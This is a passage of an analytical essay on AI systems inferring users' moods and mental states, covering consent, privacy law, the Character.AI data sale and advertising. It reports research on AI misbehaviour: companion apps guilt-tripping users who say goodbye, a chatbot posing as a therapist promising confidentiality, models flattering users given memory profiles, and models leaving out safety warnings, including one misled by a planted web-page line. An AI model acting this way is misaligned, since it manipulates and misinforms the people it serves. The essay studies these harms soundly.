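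The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) would strengthen the employees' case. A company had monitored an engineer's messages on a work account, including messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using the account for personal messages. The Court found that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts had not properly examined whether he had received advance notice, how intrusive the monitoring was, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An annual survey or a conversation with a manager would be a less intrusive way to find out whether staff are unhappy.

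The chat system could well be unlawful in Dublin too, but for a different reason. The AI Act bans the voice system, while the legality of the chat system depends on the company's assessment of its own system, which a regulator may never review unless someone complains. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties will also require employers to tell employees and their representatives before using such a system at work.

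In Sacramento, state privacy law has covered employees since 2023 and bans neither method outright. A mood score is personal information if the company uses it to build a profile, so employees can ask to see it and have errors corrected. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes employees to infer things like their performance or mental health. From January 2027, the company must also give notice if software replaces human judgement in serious decisions such as dismissal, and in many cases let employees opt out. This last rule would not apply if a manager considered the score and then made the decision himself, even if the score had influenced him.

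An employee in most other states would have fewer options, because those states' general privacy laws usually exclude people acting as employees. She might not even have a right to find out that the score existed.

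## Consent to being inferred about

Someone who signs up for a chatbot at home is freer to refuse than an employee whose company scores her messages. The chatbot user has usually accepted terms that let the provider use what she writes, so the provider can say she consented. But agreeing to share a message doesn't mean agreeing to every conclusion a model could draw from it.

Accounts of consent in medicine, research and data protection law broadly share four conditions. People must understand what they are agreeing to, have a real choice, agree to a definite purpose and be able to withdraw later. A patient can meet these conditions before a knee operation because the surgeon can describe the operation and its risks, and the patient can still refuse on the morning of the surgery. The woman who asked a chatbot to edit her sick-leave note was much less able to meet them.

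Nobody could have told the user in advance that the model would conclude she felt pressure to work, because that conclusion didn't exist until the model read her note. The provider could have warned her that it infers users' interests, health and moods, but that warning would have been too general to help her decide what to write.

Her choice was limited too. An editor has to judge how a note comes across, which can include noticing that the writer sounds anxious to please. She couldn't sensibly ask for the editing and forbid that judgement, but she might want the system to delete it afterwards. If she could refuse the stored inference only by giving up the chatbot, her acceptance of the terms mainly shows that she wanted help with a note.

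She also shared the note only to have it edited. A lasting entry about her attitude to work serves other purposes, such as personalising later conversations or choosing advertisements. If she later deletes the note, the entry may survive. Shaikh and colleagues' system merges statements drawn from different days, so someone would have to work out which parts of a merged statement depended on the note. Deletion also can't undo what an advertiser has already done with an inference.

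### Guessing what a model will conclude

The lack of advance information would matter less if people could work out what their messages reveal. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested this with 240 American adults. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each participant read four short comments by invented people and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes of the writer: age, sex, birthplace, location, education, income, occupation and relationship status. The researchers had chosen comments that each revealed one attribute, but didn't tell the participants this.

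On average, participants rated the revealed attribute as likely or very likely to be inferred 48% of the time, compared with 40% for picking at random from the five possible answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). A model could infer that one commenter was a taxi driver from a remark that people respected the commenter more for "driving them around". Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used one.

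Anyone who answered "likely" to every question would have got 100% on this score. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, which gave half the marks for spotting the revealed attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged .58. The researchers compare this with .40 for random answers, but a participant who gave the same answer to every question, whether "likely" or "unlikely", would have scored .50, so people had only a limited idea of what the comments revealed.

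Some of their mistakes were reasonable. One comment celebrated having "finally mastered sorting laundry", and they were supposed to spot that the writer was single. Many married people would see no connection. But to foresee what a model will infer, a person has to anticipate its stereotypes as well as its sound reasoning.

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it while keeping the meaning. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50%. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages, succeeded at most 24% of the time, counting only the comments in which it found something to remove.

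Participants often changed the wording but left the clue. One person's rewrite of the taxi driver's comment still said that the writer "gave them rides". The researchers examined 124 rewrites and found that paraphrasing worked in 37% of the cases where people used it, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for making the text ambiguous, though only 14 rewrites used ambiguity. The rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, which made all the rates higher than people would normally achieve.

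The task was easier than real life because participants were told what to hide, but harder, or at least less motivating, because the comments weren't about them. The study also didn't cover moods or mental health. People may be better at noticing that they sound upset than that their writing reveals their occupation. But some signs of distress are hard for anyone to notice in their own writing, such as the more frequent use of "I" found in several studies of depression.

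Even with practice, people also can't remove every revealing detail by rewriting. The sick-leave note has to mention the illness, and a more general version might not get the woman her day off.

### Eighteen people see their own inferences

Monteiro and colleagues showed people inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. Their Reflective Layer read up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and up to four messages from each conversation. It produced an average of 411 inferences per person from an average of 208 messages, or about two per message. A user who spent ten seconds on each inference would need more than an hour to read them all, so asking users to approve every one would be impractical even if the system could list them.

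The 18 participants explored the results privately and then rated about a dozen inferences each, 215 in all. For each of the tool's six categories, they chose one inference that stood out to them, and the system added the one it assessed as most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated statements such as "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

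The average comfort rating was 3.97. Afterwards, participants reported much more interest (4.33) than fear (1.72) or upset (1.67), and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference as 1 or 2. One participant, who had been a caregiver while taking demanding courses, read an inference about her perseverance under strain. It brought back memories of that time, and she was taken aback by how much she had told OpenAI.

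Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It was 3.17 for the 12 that they found intrusive but had expected, and 4.82 for the 82 that they rated lowest on both. The link between comfort and intrusiveness comes partly from the questions themselves, since people are unlikely to say they are comfortable with something that violates their boundaries. The link with surprise is more informative and matters directly for consent, because people who didn't expect an inference can't have considered it when they agreed to share their messages. Fifteen participants wondered how the system could have known something. One said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

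Participants were more often uncomfortable because an inference was wrong than because it was right about something private. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate (roughly two thirds), compared with 15 of the 166 they rated as accurate (9%).

However, participants didn't always think the system should know something about them, even if it was accurate. They saw little value in it knowing 23 of the accurate inferences. Twelve people objected that an inference fell outside what they used ChatGPT for. One used it mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember "stuff about family". The system inferred that another was interested in acting because they had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business". Monteiro and colleagues conclude that participants knew they had typed the source material but didn't see every prompt as permission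 to make lasting claims about them. These objections are what one would expect if people had consented only for a particular purpose.

Participants also rated three possible uses of each inference:

| Use | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
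| Third-party tools personalise actions they take for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even the nine participants with high general concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for the platform. One participant explained that help with writing emails was worth the intrusion on his personal boundaries, and that he had "consented and signed away that violation". His explanation is probably the best case for taking acceptance of a chatbot's terms seriously as consent, since he could name what he was giving up and what he got for it. But he made that agreement with the platform. When people thought it valuable for the system to know something, they were more comfortable with the platform using it, but no more comfortable with advertisers doing so.

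### What a sample of eighteen can show

All 18 participants lived in the US, 15 of them used language models daily, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. The researchers recruited them through their institution's participant pool, social media and personal contacts. Participants also had to upload their ChatGPT history, which the most worried users would probably have refused to do. So the comfort ratings may be too high. But the system selected half of the inferences for their sensitivity, which would tend to lower the ratings. We therefore can't use the average of 3.97 to estimate how most users would feel about most inferences.

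The 215 ratings came from 18 people and aren't independent, since one relaxed participant could contribute 12 high scores. Monteiro and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical models, but the sample is still small. Even if the participants had been a random sample of users, a result of 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 55% to 91%.

The comparison between recipients is more reliable. The same people rated the same inferences for all three uses, so differences between groups can't explain the gap of more than a point between the platform and the others. The meaning of the gap is less clear, because each question combined a recipient with a purpose. Participants may distrust advertisers, or they may dislike advertising whoever does it. The figure for third-party tools is the least reliable of the three, since about half the participants found the idea of these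 tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

Though the study was small, it shows that this discomfort can occur even among volunteers who know a good deal about AI and have chosen to use ChatGPT. Most of them found at least one inference about themselves that made them uncomfortable, so their acceptance of ChatGPT's terms was poor evidence that they would accept each inference. We can't estimate from the study how often commercial chatbots cause such discomfort, because the Reflective Layer shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT stores.

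### People who never agreed

Monteiro's participants had at least agreed to use ChatGPT and to take part in a study. But people also tell chatbots about their partners, parents and colleagues. If a woman writes that her brother has stopped answering his phone and has been drinking again, a model can infer that he is depressed, even though he has not agreed to any terms of use and may never have used a chatbot.

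Ding and colleagues used teenagers' Instagram archives to predict their questionnaire answers, but the 80 participants had written only 31.6% of the messages. The rest came from 7,970 conversation partners, about 100 for every teenager who had agreed to take part. Some of the messages dated from 2018, years before the researchers collected the first questionnaire.

To protect the partners' privacy, Ding and colleagues removed names, left the messages unread, and won't publish the archives. They acknowledge that removing identifying details doesn't guarantee anonymity. But protecting people from exposure is different from having their permission, and the partners were also analyzed. In one method, a model wrote notes on each conversation, including its guess at the partner's relationship to the participant and a record of who had confided in whom about problems such as thoughts of self-harm.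 Something a partner confided to a friend could therefore be used as evidence in a study the partner had never heard of.

Asking all the chat partners for consent would have meant telling 100 acquaintances that someone had joined a study of depression and suicide risk, which is much more sensitive than most of the chats. Excluding the partners' messages would have protected them, but it would have removed the insults and offers of support that the study was about. An ethics board can reasonably approve research without the partners' consent if it has strict safeguards and a public benefit. A company that imports a customer's messages to personalise an assistant can't use the same justification, because its purpose is commercial and it usually doesn't need approval from an independent board.

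The problem of consent seems to extend even to messages that anyone can read, as the app Samaritans Radar showed. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched it in October 2014. Twitter users who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed posted a phrase suggesting distress, such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The app didn't tell the person who had written the tweet.

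Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public and that the app only helped people notice what they might have missed. Critics, many of whom had experienced mental illness themselves, replied that a follower could be a bully or a violent former partner, who could sign up and learn when someone was most vulnerable. Some said they would stop writing honestly about their health. People could ask the charity to exclude their accounts, but only if they had heard of the app. Samaritans suspended the app after little more than a week and closed it permanently the following year.

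In terms of contextual integrity, the app left the tweet's words unchanged but added a claim about the writer's state and sent it to people the writer hadn't chosen to tell. Only the followers who received the alerts had consented, not the people whose tweets the app scanned. The app searched for fixed phrases, so it would have mistaken jokes and song lyrics for distress. A current language model would make fewer such mistakes, but that wouldn't have resolved the critics' main objection, because a correct alert is more useful to a bully than a false one.

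### When the chats change owner

The company that people did agree with may no longer exist. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. The official who oversees bankruptcies for the US Justice Department and a large group of states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it.

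In November, the company Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy Character.AI for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order letting users' chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and privacy were to lapse when the sale closed. Users can't have had this buyer in mind when they signed up, because it was formed the day before its bid, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

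Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, linked to users' profiles and internet addresses. Some of these chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The sale would also include risk scores that the company had given to users it had flagged, so the buyer would receive conclusions about people as well as their words.

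The objection covers nearly every condition of consent. According to the attorneys general, Character.AI had told users it wouldn't sell their personal information. The company may read its policy as allowing the sale, since many policies promise not to sell data but allow its transfer if the business changes hands. Few users would expect that exception to override the promise. The proposed terms set no limits on how the buyer could use the data. They also didn't require the buyer to honour deletion requests, so users could have lost the power to withdraw.

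Some users may have been misled about whether their conversations were private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The company could reply that its characters are fictional and that its policy sets out the real terms, but people decide what to confide during the conversation, when they can see the promise but not the policy.

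Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) presents the transfer of user data as a service to users, who will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says the buyer is committed to maintaining the platform's privacy standards. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

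The company's argument has some force, because many users would be upset to lose conversations they had built up over years. But this supports transferring only the chats of people who want to continue. The company could ask users whether they do, and leave everyone else's chats behind. That would make the platform less valuable to a buyer and leave less money for creditors, which is presumably why the November contract ruled out asking.

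A change of owner also makes the original consent less informed. The buyer could analyse old chats with a newer model and draw conclusions that no model could have drawn when people wrote them. A company that keeps its data and upgrades its model could do the same, but its users are at least still dealing with the company they chose.

### Children and their parents

More than 2.1 million of the Character.AI accounts offered for sale belonged to people registered as minors. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, but the earlier chats remained. The final deal excludes under-18s' accounts and data. This can't protect a child who registered with a false date of birth, and the announcement doesn't mention chats that someone wrote at 15 and still has on their account at 18.

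Researchers who study children usually ask for both a parent's permission and the child's assent, which is the child's own agreement to take part. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants under 18 gave assent alongside a parent's or guardian's consent, and those who were 18 consented for themselves. Each participant downloaded their own archive and handed it over, so nobody could collect the messages without the teenager's help.

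This arrangement protects a child from a parent who would volunteer her messages and from researchers who might take advantage of her inexperience. It does less to ensure that parent and child are well informed. The parent may understand the risks of research but doesn't know what the messages contain, while the teenager knows what she wrote but, if she is like the adults in *Beyond PII*, will struggle to predict what a model could infer from it. Many of the friends who wrote to these teenagers were presumably minors too, and their parents had no say.

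Parents and children can also have opposing interests in what a model infers about the child. A 14-year-old who writes to friends about her sexuality may care more about hiding it from her parents than from a technology company. If consenting on her behalf gave a parent the right to see the results, the analysis could reveal her sexuality to that parent.

The law mostly handles children's consent by setting an age. In the US, online services need a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13, but federal law has no such rule for a 14-year-old. Under the GDPR, where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. The GDPR's preamble adds that preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child shouldn't need a parent's consent, presumably because some children need help with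 something happening at home. These rules don't suit a chatbot playing a therapist well. A lonely 13-year-old might have the same reasons for keeping her conversations with it private as she would with a counsellor, but a counsellor has professional duties to her and wouldn't normally sell her file.

### Acting without consent to prevent a suicide

Some people would say consent matters less when a life is at stake. Doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, and a person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to judge her own interests. Crises often pass, and someone who would have refused monitoring may later be glad that a system detected the crisis. If a company asked all its users for consent in advance, the people who refused might include some of those at greatest risk.

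This argument is persuasive, but how much it justifies depends on what the inference is used for. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk in a given week. A system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 11 of every 12 flags would be mistaken. Showing everyone flagged the number of a crisis line would briefly puzzle or annoy those flagged by mistake. Sending the police to their homes would frighten thousands of people who were in no danger, and could harm some of them.

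Who receives the inference also matters. Samaritans Radar had a good purpose, preventing suicide, but it alerted a person's followers to a worrying tweet instead of contacting the person who wrote it. A chatbot that responds only to its user doesn't spread the inference. It can also ask the user whether she is thinking of suicide, which gives her a chance to correct the inference. The New York and California rules for companion chatbots mainly require this kind of response to the user.

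The exception is most convincing when a system has to infer very little. If a user writes that she wants to die tonight, she has told the chatbot herself, and most people would expect it to respond. The case is much weaker for searching everyone's histories for late-night use or a high rate of "I", partly because such signs are poor evidence. Sehgal and colleagues' classifier did only slightly better than chance with depression, and predicting a suicide attempt is likely to be harder because attempts are much rarer. Knowing about the scanning could also deter people from confiding in anyone online, as some of Radar's critics said it would. A system that saved a few people by analysing everyone's messages could lead to other deaths this way, and nobody has measured how many.

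An emergency is temporary, so it can't justify keeping the inference indefinitely or using it for something else. Once the danger has passed, the user can be asked, like anyone else, whether she wants the system to keep the inference. If nobody asks her or deletes it, a flag raised to protect her could become an asset of a bankrupt company, as the risk scores of Character.AI's users did.

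## How adapting to an inferred state can harm

A company can harm someone with an inference it never shares. Suppose an assistant has stored the claim that the woman with the sick-leave note feels work pressure while sick. If the claim is wrong, the assistant might hold back messages about the project to let her rest, and she could miss a deadline change. If it is right, the company could use it to sell her a loan on the evening when she is least able to think it over. Better models would make the missed deadline less likely, but they would also let companies identify more people when they are vulnerable.

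Adapting to a correctly inferred state can also do harm, even when the developers mean to help. For example, a chatbot might agree with insecure users when it should correct them. Researchers have measured some of these harms in apps that people use, and others only in experiments. Mood-based advertising is probably feared most, but claims that it harms people still rest mainly on argument.

### Advertising and users' moods

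In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was .02 standard deviations, too small to notice in any one person, and a word count is only a rough guide to feelings. The software classified posts and not their readers, so Facebook didn't adapt the feeds to anyone's mood. But the experiment did show that a company could slightly shift what people express by changing which posts they see.

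In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. In 2025 a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt this way. The company, now called Meta, rejected her account. The document is evidence that Facebook's staff saw a commercial use for inferred moods, but it doesn't show that any teenager saw an advertisement because of one.

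Chatbots give advertising companies a much more direct source of information about people's feelings. Since 16 December 2025, Meta (2025) has used conversations with its AI features to choose posts and advertisements in most regions. Its example is a chat about hiking that leads to advertisements for boots. Fortune's *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025) reports that users can't opt out. Meta says that it doesn't show advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories, and neither includes ordinary moods. The "health" exclusion presumably covers a user who tells Meta AI about her depression, but it may not cover one who says she has been lonely since she moved to a new city.

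OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages before an auction decides which advertisement appears. In August, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the selection depended on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. According to an OpenAI help page, when the personalisation setting is off, the current chat still influences the advertisements, but other chats don't.

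OpenAI's exclusions go further than Meta's. Its *Ad policies* (2026) rule out advertisements in conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental distress, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. A passing reference doesn't necessarily count, so the sick-leave note might still qualify for an advertisement. To follow this policy, OpenAI has to infer that someone is grieving or lonely, and when it fails to notice, the advertisement appears. The exclusion also applies only to the conversation itself, so a widow who asks about suitcases the morning after a long talk about her husband could still see advertisements.

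OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisers never see chats and receive only aggregate figures, such as numbers of views and clicks. This keeps a user's feelings from the advertiser, but it wouldn't prevent exploitation, because OpenAI matches advertisements to users. Software that learns which advertisements get clicks could learn that certain products sell well to people who write in short sentences at 2 am, even if nobody had created a category for miserable users. The risk would be greater if the seller could talk to the user. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. Such an agent could notice that a customer is upset, as a human salesperson can, but could do so with millions of customers at once.

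There is no public evidence that Meta or OpenAI selects advertisements by mood, and both companies' policies would forbid some forms of the practice. The case against it is about incentives. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, before the company began to expect heavy losses. In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep its chatbot free of advertisements.

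### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Exploiting an inferred state works only if tailoring a message to it changes what people do. Most experiments have tested tailoring to traits or demographics rather than states. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, ran Facebook advertisements for a beauty retailer that reached about 3.1 million women. They tailored some advertisements to extraverts and others to introverts, and used Likes to find audiences likely to be one or the other. Women who saw an advertisement matching their inferred personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one.

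Only 390 of the women bought anything, or about one in 8,000. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, there were roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 women in the matched group and 10 in the mismatched group. A retailer would welcome the extra sales, but the matching made no difference for nearly every woman. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) also pointed out that Facebook's software selected who in each audience saw the advertisements, partly by predicting who would respond. The women in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the matching.

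Larger experiments with language models have found that tailoring messages makes them little more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to a reader's demographics and politics were no more persuasive on average than generic ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, much less than training a model specifically to persuade did.

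Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) obtained a more worrying result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent knew facts such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving participants towards its side. Without it, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Plausible values for the 81% increase range from 26% to 161%, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

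These results suggest that tailoring messages to stable characteristics usually has a small effect. None of the experiments tailored a message to what someone was feeling at the time. Doing so could have a larger effect, since a person who is exhausted or frightened about money may accept an offer that she would refuse a week later. It could also have a smaller effect, because models estimate momentary feelings poorly. Testing this would require real purchases, and an ethics board might reasonably object to an experiment that tried to sell things to people in distress.

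### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best evidence that products in use exploit people's emotions comes from how they respond when a user says goodbye, which takes very little inference to detect. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), scripted users chatted with popular companion apps and then said they were leaving. Averaged across five apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some made the user feel guilty for going, and some hinted at a secret or a photograph that the user would miss. In others, the character ignored the goodbye or, in role-play, physically held the user back. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion app doesn't need them to function.

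The researchers then reproduced the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people exposed to the most effective tactics sent up to 14 times as many messages as people who received a neutral farewell. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Many also felt manipulated and said they would be more likely to stop using the app.

The tactics appear in real products, and experiments show that they can prolong a conversation. A few extra messages are a minor harm. The more serious concern is that months of such replies could make lonely users more dependent or keep them from seeing friends, which the study didn't measure. The study also doesn't show what the companies intended. A model trained to keep conversations going could learn to make people feel guilty for leaving even if no designer asked for it.

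### Flattery from a stored profile

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about a user makes models more sycophantic. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and then gave five models either a student's full chat history or a short memory profile drawn from it. The models then advised on personal conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

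Giving models a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the history was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so part of its increase came simply from having had a long conversation.

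Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. It used 3,298 test messages from 953 invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, from roughly 22%. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the fit between the person and the claim. However, the researchers wrote each message to make a model likely to agree with that particular user, so the effect is probably larger than it would be in ordinary chats.

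In the same experiment, the models also adapted to users without relying on memory. They agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when a message suggested that its writer didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the writer seemed open to it. The chatbot was therefore least likely to challenge the people who were least likely to look for a second opinion.

Giving a model a user's profile can also narrow its advice. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models open requests for advice, with and without profiles of invented users. They pooled the suggestions and had a model mark which ones would be useful to each user. On average, answers written without a profile included 81% of the useful suggestions, while those written with one included 43%. The omissions varied with characteristics such as gender,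 age and physical health. Although a shorter list can be easier to use, the missing suggestions had been judged useful to that user.

More accurate inference can make this kind of harm worse. Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate political explanations that models had written with and without the students' chat histories. The explanations leaned further towards a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred those views. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another form of agreement, in which a user mentions something that isn't in the assistant's memory and the assistant claims to remember it.

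These studies examined what models wrote but did not measure how it affected readers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of those effects. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the flattering chatbot more. It is therefore plausible that a user's profile could lead a model to flatter them and that the flattery could lead to worse decisions, but no experiment has followed the same people through both steps.

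### Warnings that disappear

A system can also harm someone by trying not to overwhelm them. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens after a user mentions that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms during an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu. Five models wrote memory notes after the chat. Most turned the remark into a lasting description of the user, and GPT-6 Luna added an instruction to avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. The models then answered questions about health, money, law and safety with those notes in memory. Two other models checked each answer for information that could change the user's decision or protect them from harm.

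| Model | Answers missing critical information, with no note about the user's character | Increase after the remark about anxiety | Increase after a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14 points | 47 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 7 points | 15 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5 points | 10 points |
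| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 3 points (may be chance) | 7 points |

After the remark about anxiety, between 75% and 94% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. This makes the harm hard to detect, because every sentence in such an answer can be true. In an extreme case, Gemini had a false note about the user's preferences that came from a visible but easily missed line on a web page. The user asked where to put a generator out of the rain and had a garage attached to the house. Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide.

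The evidence that remembering a user's anxiety does harm is weaker than the table suggests. When Cahyono used the same chat without the anxious remark as the comparison, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase in omissions, of 8 points. For the other models, having an earlier chat in memory may explain much of the loss. But in a separate test, a note describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised omissions in three of the five models by 7 to 12 points, compared with an irrelevant note of similar length. A stated preference for brevity had a larger effect than either the remark or the note. The test didn't involve real users, so nobody knows how many would have noticed what was missing or asked a follow-up question.

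Knowing who a user is can also change how a model interprets other people's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as what Kevin would most likely feel after an unexpected promotion. The user's background shouldn't affect the answer, because the question is about Kevin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80% with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users and 77% with profiles of disadvantaged ones.

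Fang and colleagues stress the gap between scores with richer and poorer user profiles, which appeared in several of the better models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gap was less than 3 percentage points, or about one question on a 33-question test. Adding any profile at all lowered its score by more than 10 points. Some smaller models did slightly better with the disadvantaged profiles. The models are now old, and the test shows that irrelevant details can distract a model but doesn't show that poorer users receive worse emotional support. It suggests that an assistant could misjudge a user's account of a quarrel with her sister because of something it remembers about her job.

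### Detecting a crisis and responding to it

Providers also look for signs that a user may be suicidal, in which case failing to adapt could be fatal. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so the same rate would mean about 1.8 million people a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warns that small changes in measurement can change the result a lot because these conversations are so rare.

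The response to signs of self-harm depends on the provider and the user's age. ChatGPT suggests crisis lines and encourages users to contact people they trust. Since September 2025, if OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, trained staff also review the case and can alert the parent. OpenAI said it might contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a lighter response by Anthropic, in which a small model scans conversations and displays a banner with sources of human help.

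At ChatGPT's scale, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people each week would produce about 12 million false alarms. A needless banner does little harm, but a needless alert to a parent could seriously harm a teenager who was writing about abuse at home or something else she had good reason to keep from her family. Human review should prevent some of these mistakes, but it requires reviewers to read intimate conversations that the teenager thought were private. Companies have published very little about how often their alerts are wrong, so the harm from false alarms is hard to measure.

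A system can detect that a user is in danger and still fail to act on it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI still let the conversations continue. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The dispute is about whether the response was adequate. If both sides' figures are right, the software detected the danger repeatedly, and a more accurate detector would have made little difference.

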